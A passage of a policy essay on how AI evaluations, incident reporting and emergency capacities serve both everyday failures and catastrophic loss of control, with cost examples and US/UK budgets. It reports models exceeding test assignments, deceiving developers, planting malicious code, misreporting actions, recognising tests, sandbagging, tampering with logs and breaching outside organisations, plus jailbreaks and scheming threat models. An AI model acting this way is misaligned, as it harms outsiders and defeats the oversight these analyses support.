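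The most informative tests were on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's security experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The model also found a way to gain extra privileges on a well-protected operating system.

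On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. This may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

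The tests were only partly responsible for these decisions. OpenAI already had a programme that gave vetted security researchers more access than ordinary users, and it paused training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack, not a test result. It is also hard to tell how much the limits helped. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, compared with 92% under the programme for vetted defenders. The limits take a useful tool away from criminals, but also from honest researchers outside the programme who use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first.

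Different testers might also have led OpenAI to a different decision. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone, it might have concluded that Astra fell short of the Critical level.

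Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI staff had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

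This is stronger evidence that results can change a decision, because the company had already planned the launch. But a recent incident may also have made managers more cautious. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent running on a different model got online during training. Whether shelving GPT-6.1 was an improvement depends on what customers lost. Jain said the new model was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers could still use the existing Astra, so they lost fairly little by waiting.

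Government testing has mostly led developers to fix flaws. In 2025, the US testing centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. Its demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week. Its experts later found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI now retests new models against known jailbreaks, and says none of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks let Astra produce a working attack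 on its benchmark.

Repairs like these are clearly improvements, since they cost little and remove nothing useful to customers. But a testing centre would need many of them to cover its costs. The US centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor thinks it will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If fixing a flaw saves users $1 million on average, the centre would need ten fixes a year to justify a $10 million budget and 100 to justify $100 million, unless some of its results also change bigger decisions.

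Developers sometimes go ahead despite a worrying result. Before Astra's release, the UK institute put it through simulated hacking tests that seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked targets on the simulated internet. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip malicious code into their projects. OpenAI published these findings on the day it released the model. The institute later reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Releasing the model may still have been reasonable, because the tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards. But if no plausible result would have delayed the release, the tests were useful only for what people learned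 from them about later models and safeguards.

### How tests miss danger

OpenAI's own tests of Astra had been more reassuring. In one, staff gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier way to cheat, by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra did go out of bounds in the UK institute's simulations. OpenAI had warned that its test covered only two planted targets and provided limited evidence about other situations. A test for misconduct in one place has a low d for misconduct elsewhere, even if it detects the kind its designers had in mind very well.

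A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to examine Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at one setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra would act elsewhere.

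In the three-policy example, suppose a test would normally flag 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If dangerous systems recognise the test half the time and always behave well when they do, the share of them it flags, d, falls to 40%. The average cost of testing then rises from 13.8 to 20.2, slightly more than the cost of doing nothing.

Nobody knows whether Astra changes its behaviour that much. OpenAI also had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final step of more than 54,000 of its employees' past tasks. Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 9.6% of them, but it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Astra still received fewer flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. This makes the comparison more credible, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found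 that Astra could deliberately underperform, when told to, without its monitors noticing. There is no evidence that Astra did this on its own initiative, but the finding makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities weaker evidence that a model lacks them.

Flawed questions can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and concluded that developers should stop using it to measure coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, according to The Decoder. It has since dropped one of its own tests of AI research ability, partly because some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. A government that used such a test to find models capable of dangerous work would underestimate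 them, which would lower d.

### How tests raise false alarms

The same audit also found a problem that could raise scores rather than lower them: leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training and could remember the answers. OpenAI suspects that remembering answers also inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it remembered from the following year. To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

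Remembered answers raise f when a test is meant to find models that can work out new attacks. Test conditions that are too easy also raise f. Digital Watch notes that nobody defends the UK institute's simulated networks and that the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds there might fail against a bank with a competent security team.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise f as well as lower d. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outsiders only when it had worked out that they weren't real, its behaviour would be much less alarming. The institute is investigating this but points out that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real incidents.

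Testers often have to choose which kind of error to risk. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon might need. The company treats 80%, the experts' score, as a warning level. Astra scored 63.3%, below that level, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals this way makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to overestimate a safe one.

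Setting the warning level involves the same choice. In another test, models predict which changes to a virus's protein shell will still let the virus assemble. OpenAI set a preliminary warning level of 0.600 after consulting experts. Astra passed with a score of 0.528, but the same score would have triggered a warning if the level had been 0.5. Ziosi and colleagues describe how established risk management sets criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk, so that a developer can't adjust them to suit a product it wants to sell. Setting criteria first is useful, but it can't establish that 0.600 is the right level.

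Some tests stop distinguishing between models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At least one model had already reached that level.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can handle tasks that take a person 100 hours. If a government treats every result above 16 hours as an alarm, it will flag dangerous models and many safe ones. Among models above 16 hours, d and f are then both 100%, and the average cost is 43, which is the cost of restricting everything plus the wasted 3. If the government ignores such results, d and f are both zero and the average cost is 23. Longer tasks would make the test useful again, but they are expensive to build and may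 not stay difficult for long.

There are no reliable estimates of d or f for any of these evaluations when they are used to predict catastrophe. To estimate them, testers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and no model has caused a catastrophe. Errors are easier to measure for filters that block harmful requests, because experts can label the requests beforehand. The nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests and wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 1%. OpenAI had improved detection but increased false alarms, and customers can see the size of both changes.

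### When the test does the damage

Testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and in 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had breached outside organisations during evaluations. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, covered three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that two of its released models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal one broke into real systems during badly configured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

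These breaches count against the claim that evaluation is a no-regret measure, meaning that its benefits would at least equal its costs even if the system was never dangerous. In that case, the test from the second row of the table costs 3 for testing capacity and, with f at 10%, an average of 4 for needless restrictions. Its everyday benefits must therefore be worth at least 7, plus any damage the test does to outsiders. An advocate who compares those benefits only with the testing budget counts less than half of the cost.

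Damage to outsiders is another externality, and a developer that had to compensate its victims would probably spend more on keeping its models contained.

The breaches had some value because they revealed what the models would do before millions of people used them. The UK institute designed its simulated attacks after seeing models attack real open-source projects, and OpenAI designed its test with the forbidden system after the Hugging Face attack. But testers could have learned much of this without real victims. And if OpenAI is right that its commercial safeguards would have stopped the July attack, customers using the same model would not have caused that particular harm.

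Most of the damage is avoidable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has made its test environments more isolated and now uses a fully offline version of the July hacking test. Irregular also works without public internet access. The UK institute used other AI models to simulate the responses of every website and program, so Astra had nothing real to attack.

An isolated test environment is artificial, which makes it easier for a model to recognise. In its simulation of employees' past tasks, OpenAI had an AI judge pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated version. The judge picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so this simulation was fairly realistic. A cruder simulation would protect outsiders just as well, but a model would be more likely to detect the test and behave well because of it.

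Whether evaluation is no-regret therefore depends on the test. Sending made-up refund requests to an agent with no access to real money is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and it may be worthwhile just for the mistakes it helps prevent. Asking a powerful model to break into computers, with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet, could do more harm than good even if the model would never have caused a catastrophe.

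### How accurate everyday tests need to be

Buyers can benefit from a mediocre test because they have to choose something anyway. Suppose a shop is deciding between two refund agents, and the better one would save it $2,000 a year more than the other. A random choice would be right half the time. A published test that ranks the agents correctly 70% of the time is therefore worth an average of $400 a year to the shop, or $2 million a year across 5,000 shops. (The earlier figure of $10 million was for a test that was always right and shops that would all otherwise have bought the worse agent.) Even a test that is right only 55% of the time would be worth $500,000 a year. A wrong choice does limited harm, since the shop can switch.

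A ranking helps buyers only if it reflects something they care about. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, can give higher scores to longer answers just because they have more chances to include something the graders want. On the raw scores, GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol 58.4 to 55.6. After OpenAI adjusts for length, GPT-5.6 Sol leads 57.0 to 56.5. A hospital that wanted short, clear answers could buy the wrong model if it looked only at the raw scores. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's published HealthBench results nearly three weeks after release because of a configuration error.

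Tests used to guide repairs can be even less accurate, because engineers can check each reported fault before changing anything. If a product has 20 faults that would each cost $50,000, a test that finds two of them saves $100,000. That justifies a $10,000 test, even if engineers also waste a few days on false reports. When the US centre reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could try the attack itself, so it didn't have to trust the centre's judgement about risk.

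Tests of Astra's hacking ability also had an everyday benefit. They found previously unknown flaws in browsers, an operating system and a widely used cloud database, which the testers have reported or are reporting to the people who can fix them. However, a company could get this benefit more directly by paying for a search for flaws instead of an evaluation.

Showing that a product is secure takes much more accuracy than choosing between two products. OpenAI's automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read, and the model resisted 99.79% of the attempts. At that rate, a criminal who sent 10,000 such messages would still succeed about 21 times. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used a harder set of attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop could sensibly use that result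 to choose between the two models, but it could not safely give the agent unlimited access to its bank account on that basis.

Evaluations need to be most accurate when a developer is deciding whether to release a potentially catastrophic model, because the developer may not be able to undo a mistake. A developer can act on a bad result without treating a good one as proof of safety. OpenAI could reasonably shelve GPT-6.1 after two poor results, since it lost only a product launch and could improve the model. Two good results would have been much weaker grounds for removing Astra's safeguards.

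## Whether the same capacities serve small and extreme failures

A test that helps a shop choose an AI agent to handle refunds may be useless for predicting a catastrophe. If alarms, response teams and emergency plans also work only for small failures, a government that justifies them by everyday savings could be badly prepared for the worst ones. How much preparing for small failures helps with extreme ones depends on what each requires, and governments have misjudged this before.

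### Ready for flu

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first findings of the official COVID-19 inquiry, concludes that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. In one scenario in the government's 2019 risk assessment, influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In another, a new disease resembling SARS caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. No scenario described a new disease other than flu spreading through the whole country.

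Officials thought the flu plan could be adapted, and one slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the national strategy, written in 2011, was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading. It was therefore a plan for coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and contained nothing about suppressing the outbreak. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown that no department had planned for.

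One of the most important capacities the country lacked was a larger version of one it already had. Health officials had routine systems to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them during small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. These were the right kind of systems for a pandemic, but they were far too small. Hallett thinks they would have been ready to expand if planners had considered small outbreaks and pandemics together.

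Preparing for more diseases would not have been enough if planners had still assumed that they couldn't stop any of them from spreading. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that this assumption did more damage than the focus on flu. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months, but Hallett makes the same criticism of the strategy.

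Broader planning also takes more resources. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office, said it didn't have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, thought the government should build generic capabilities useful in many emergencies, instead of planning a detailed response to each. His approach is sensible, but the inquiry's report includes no estimate of how many lives such capabilities would have saved.

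### Rating capabilities across many crises

Mengesha and colleagues looked for generic capabilities of this kind in an August 2026 pilot study. They considered four classes of threat: AI escaping human control, AI helping someone concentrate power, AI contributing to biological disasters, and AI contributing to cyber disasters. They used three either-or questions to divide each class into eight cases. For cyber disasters, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few people or many have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

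The pilot's scenarios were chosen to cover as many combinations as possible, whether or not they seemed likely. It has 28 scenarios, or 29 by another count in the paper, out of a possible 32. Planners who only collect the scenarios that worry them can end up with a skewed list. Of 15 scenarios that US emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities favoured responses to terrorism.

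Each capability in the pilot pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "compute" means cutting off the chips and servers that an AI system runs on. For each scenario, the raters judge, yes or no, whether it creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

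Suppose an AI model copies itself onto rented servers and starts a global disaster that would not threaten humanity's survival. Only cutting off the servers would end the crisis, but other customers would lose service for a week. The raters might give the ability to cut them off a 3 for effectiveness and a 2 for side effects. The table shows whether the scenario would count in that ability's favour under each of five decision rules.

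| Rule | What the capability must do in a scenario | Cutting off the servers |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need and help at least partly, without severe side effects | Counts |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Counts |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort | Does not count |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute | Counts |
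| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival | Does not count |

Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of all scenarios that count towards it. Mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start on these before choosing a rule. Some of the work would be cheap, such as deciding in advance which agency leads the response to each type of crisis.

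The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Under it, mobilising institutions scored 4% (about one scenario), while containing an AI system's deployment scored 32% (about nine), the highest of any capability. Mobilising institutions helped a little in most crises but almost never ended one. A government that funded only the most widely useful capabilities could therefore be well organised but unable to stop the AI system causing the harm.

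Of the 13 capabilities rated, nine were useful in at least one global catastrophe that did not threaten human survival. The other four were needed in existential scenarios but not in those lesser global catastrophes, and all were forms of containment, covering compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. These four may also be needed for less severe threats. Containing deployment was decisive in about nine scenarios, but the library has only seven existential ones, so at least two of the nine were national crises or cyber scenarios whose severity nobody had rated.

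Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 95% chance of working, all 12 would work only 54% of the time. If a government left out one of them because it had no everyday use, the response would always fail. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities and drew more on institutions that governments already have. Mengesha and colleagues put the gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 38% for biological scenarios and 36% for cyber.

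These results are tentative, as the team acknowledges. Its own members did the rating, and they covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. One of the 52 unrated capabilities could easily rank above those rated highest so far.

The pilot's "no-regret" label can also mislead readers looking for everyday benefits. The mildest severity level in the library is a national or systemic crisis, so the team did not rate anything as small as a faulty refund agent. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. A high score therefore means that a capability is useful in many different disasters, not that it justifies its cost in a year without one. The team also compared the library with five possible worlds that the UK government has described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but the library's overall fit with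 the world where AI progress is slowest was only 14%.

### What a loss of control requires

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine the kind of crisis that needed the most capabilities in the pilot. They define a loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and anti-malware software, essential but say they may not be enough.

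When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they soon got around its repairs, but OpenAI could eventually shut them down because it controlled the model and the systems running it. If the model had copied itself to rented servers in several countries, OpenAI would have needed help from other companies and perhaps from governments that could compel those companies to help. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

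Early detection is difficult because experts disagree about which abilities and warning signs matter. Few outsiders check developers' tests and monitoring, and people can modify openly available models where nobody is watching. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey. A monitor that checks an agent's refunds against its permissions would not detect an agent that stayed within them while waiting for a better opportunity.

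Responders also need to know when an incident has become an emergency, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this. They want developers to set rules for escalation and practise using them. National leaders need practice too, because a company's drill for a runaway refund agent would not show whether anyone in government can order a data centre to shut down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which participants played senior US security officials and recommended a government response.

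Some of the RAND report's other recommendations, including incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns, would be useful in ordinary years. Tracking who has large amounts of computing power and preparing to contain an AI system quickly are less obviously useful day to day.

Small incidents might still provide useful practice. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". If severe cases develop from mild ones, a team that handles many deviations will learn skills it will need later. But if the most dangerous systems behave well until they can no longer be stopped, responders will learn little about those systems from a long record of small incidents.

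Everyday resilience may also make drastic action easier to justify. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes automatic cut-offs for an accidental loss of control and graduated measures against an AI system that resists. He argues that officials will find it easier to authorise a large shutdown if society can cope without the systems they switch off. Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being right and ignoring a real emergency would cost $50 billion, so the expected loss from doing nothing is $2.5 billion. An official weighing the costs would refuse a shutdown if it might cost $4 billion because hospitals and banks have no way to work without the affected data centres. Backups that cut the cost to $1 billion should change that decision.

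### Component by component

The table compares eight components of a programme. The last column shows how much of the worst-case need each component would already cover if a government or company built it for everyday use. These entries are judgements, because nobody has measured this.

| Component | Everyday benefit | Value in an extreme case | Evidence | Overlap (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
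| Incident and near-miss reporting | Other organisations fix the same flaw | Officials learn of dangerous behaviour early | OpenAI's late warning led Australia to close a vulnerable website. Aviation can't separate the effect on accidents from other improvements | Large |
| Logging | Shows whose accounts an agent changed | Shows what an escaped system did and where it went | Agents in the July tests tried to tamper with logs | Large for basic records, partial for secure ones |
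| Monitoring | Stops runaway payments | May reveal an attempt to evade control | An alert came two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but staff let the test continue | Partial |
| Test laboratories | Help buyers choose and developers fix flaws | Measure dangerous abilities before release | Government testers' findings led to quick repairs. Nobody knows how well tests predict catastrophe | Partial |
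| Exercises | Staff learn whom to call | Officials discover which powers they lack | Smith and colleagues report four runs of one exercise, with no real crisis to compare them with | Partial |
| Lead agency and contact list | Warnings reach the right person | Agencies and countries act together | High scores in the pilot. Services Australia took about 36 hours to find OpenAI's email | Large |
| Backups and manual procedures | Faster recovery from outages | Essential services survive a shutdown | The CrowdStrike outage shows the cost of slow recovery. The extreme benefit rests on argument | Large |
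| Shutdown authority over compute | Small, since providers can already disconnect their own customers | Stops copies running on other companies' servers | The pilot's ratings of containment | Small |

Shutdown authority is the hardest capacity to justify by its everyday benefits, although money may not be the main obstacle. Passing a law that lets an official disconnect servers could be fairly cheap. But using the power by mistake would harm innocent customers, and a government could abuse it. These risks are reasons to limit the power, and savings in ordinary years don't reduce them.

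The everyday version of a component may also fall short of what the worst case requires. Suppose basic logs cost a company $2 million a year and save it $5 million. Keeping a second copy where no agent can alter it, which would also satisfy the federal practices of October 2026, costs another $1 million but saves only $200,000 more in ordinary incidents. A manager who considers each purchase separately will buy only the basic logs. The remaining $800,000 of the upgrade has to be justified by protection against severe incidents. That is still much easier than justifying the whole $3 million the company would have to spend if it had no logs.

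In cyber defence, the capacities that serve small and extreme failures probably overlap more than in most fields. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, a 2026 National Academies publication favours resilience over restricting access in the long term, and describes defenders using AI to find and fix flaws continuously. A hospital that repairs its software faster is safer from both ordinary criminals and a large AI-driven attack, though a much more capable attacker might still find a flaw the hospital had missed.

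### Protection as a by-product

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, sees this kind of overlap as a way to get protection that people would not otherwise support. Many arguments for preventing catastrophe appeal to the distant future, which most people seem to give little weight. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25% a year, so they valued a life saved then at little more than 1% of one saved today. Baum suggests looking for measures people already want instead of trying to change their values.

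Some measures have *co-benefits*, his term for benefits unrelated to catastrophe. These correspond to the everyday benefits of AI spending. Others can be *mainstreamed*, or built into existing work, as when a town includes protection from storm surges in its ordinary urban planning. For AI, he suggests writing rules that cover several technologies at once, so that concern about one builds support for regulating another. He also hopes that an AI system designed to be safe would be useful enough to attract people who don't worry about AI risk.

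Governments and researchers have begun to treat AI emergencies in this way. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. This would use existing contacts and be faster than negotiating a treaty.

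Including AI in general emergency planning can also create false confidence. UK risk assessments said for years that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the government produced no such plan when the inquiry asked for it. A government could likewise add AI to its list of emergencies without training responders or giving anyone the power to disconnect a server.

Baum also thought that better public health systems would help with pandemics of every size, so people didn't need to agree on how severe a pandemic could be. The UK's experience five years later only partly supports this. Contact tracing was useful in both small and large outbreaks, but a system built for a few cases could not handle millions, and ordinary outbreaks gave nobody a reason to pay for the extra capacity.

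He estimates that people could reduce a large part of the total risk of global catastrophe, probably a large majority, without appealing to the distant future. But he reached this estimate by surveying possible actions without measuring their effects, and it includes actions that people would support because a catastrophe might happen in their own lifetimes. Someone who ignores catastrophe altogether would have only the co-benefits as a reason to act, and these would justify doing less.

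Baum acknowledges that relying on co-benefits stops working when a measure demands a large sacrifice. His examples include giving up a dangerous technology and permanently blockading island nations against disease. He thinks some of these might be justified only by their benefits to the distant future. For measures of moderate cost, Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest a less demanding justification based on the lives of people alive today. That still requires a claim about the probability of catastrophe, which the search for co-benefits was meant to avoid.

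The pilot did not measure everyday value, so it can't show which measures would go unfunded if funding depended on co-benefits. The table of components suggests that the most likely are shutdown authority over compute and the more secure kinds of logging. A government could justify funding the shared parts of a programme by their everyday value and decide on these other measures separately. It would have to specify the other measures at the start, because an agency that judges its success by ordinary incidents has little reason to add them later.

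## Whether capacity can be built after the danger is clear

A government can safely put off a measure with little everyday use, such as the power to disconnect an AI system's servers, only if a clear warning comes early enough to put the measure in place before serious damage begins. Until then, waiting saves money each year that the measure isn't needed.

### Warning time and building time

The risk of waiting to build a capacity depends on two lengths of time. *Warning time* runs from a clear sign of danger to the start of serious damage. *Building time* is how long it takes to make the capacity usable. If building time is longer than warning time, a country that waits for a clear sign is unprotected for the difference.

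Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and, once the danger arrives, each year without the programme adds $1 billion of damage. The table shows how far in the future the warning must come for waiting to save more than it loses.

| Building time | Warning time | Time unprotected | Extra damage | Waiting pays if the warning is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | None | None | At any distance |
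| 15 months | 12 months | 3 months | $250 million | More than 2.5 years away |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | $1 billion | More than 10 years away |
| 24 months | 3 months | 21 months | $1.75 billion | More than 17.5 years away |

An emergency effort that cut building time from 24 months to 15 would make waiting much more attractive. But if the programme brings $60 million a year in everyday benefits, waiting saves only $40 million a year, and in the third row waiting is worthwhile only if the warning is more than 25 years away.

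Nobody knows how much warning a dangerous AI system would give. The Institute for Progress thinks that automated AI research could speed up progress quickly and with little notice. It cites statements from leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast that over 99% of the work will be automated by 2032. A capacity that takes two years to build would be ready at the end of 2028 if work began in December 2026. That may be too late if the company leaders are right, but it would be about three years early if METR's forecast is correct. Both dates are for the automation of AI research, and we don't know when serious damage would begin, or whether it would.

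### Fifteen months of American preparation

The time it takes to build capacity is easier to study. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST and its testing centre to work with outside specialists on standards, response strategies and tools for AI incidents. NIST held its workshop on AI incident management almost ten months later, on 14 May 2026. The workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, outline plans for separate guidance on attacks on AI and on other failures.

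The ten voluntary practices appeared on 16 October, 15 months after the Action Plan. The workshop report and a road map followed in November. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and its guidance on keeping logs, but the road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

Fifteen months of work therefore produced advice, the easiest kind of capacity to build because it needs no new law and little equipment. But this was the pace of ordinary administration. In an emergency, officials could presumably have written ten practices in a few weeks, though perhaps not such good ones.

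AI systems improved a great deal in the same period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 214 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, before NIST held its workshop, the estimate was at least 16 hours, more than four times as long. METR lowered some recent estimates by up to 20% between the two, so the increase was slightly larger if GPT-5's estimate was one of them.

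The Institute for Progress uses an older estimate that this length doubles every seven months, which implies roughly a fourfold increase between the Action Plan and the October practices. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which would imply about a thirteenfold increase. Progress may have been fast without speeding up, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, had found no recent acceleration by August 2026.

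Some preparations remain useful even when AI advances quickly. An emergency phone number works however capable the models are, and so does the advice to rebuild damaged systems from clean copies. Tests go out of date much sooner, as METR found when its tasks became too easy for newer models. A government that had bought a set of tests in 2025 would already need new ones, so it gains more from employing people who can write tests than from owning any one set.

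Records are the clearest example of what a government or company can't obtain later. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old logs it had kept. Legal powers can also take a long time to obtain, as the fate of this year's bills in Congress suggests.

### What governments pay for testing

The US testing centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. That amount was a maximum, since the instructions that accompanied the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's research on AI but only "up to" $10 million for the centre.

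| Budget | Amount a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Spent or expired, with no full budget yet for 2027 |
| H.R. 9363, the bill to make the centre permanent | $20 million | Approved by a House committee |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Institute for Progress proposal | At least $84 million, with 184 staff | Not adopted |
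| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (nearly $90 million) | In operation |

The British figure is the institute's own, from 2025. The UK spends about nine times as much on its institute as the US spends on its centre, although the American economy is roughly eight times larger. The comparison isn't exact, because other American agencies also test AI and the British institute funds outside research.

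The UK also shows that a government can build a testing body fairly quickly if it wants one. It announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned the taskforce into an institute that November, and published the first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the funding announcement. However, the earliest tests were much simpler than the institute's current ones.

The Institute for Progress budget comes to about $457,000 per staff member, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people. More money wouldn't immediately bring in the other 162 people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people who can do this work easily earn more in private companies, and he wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". The Institute for Progress calls its figure a minimum and thinks managing a real acceleration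 in AI research would take substantially more.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, also wants a larger budget. A draft he published in June with Democrat Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. When the committee considered the separate bill for the centre, he proposed raising its $20 million to the same figure, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have voted for the amendment.

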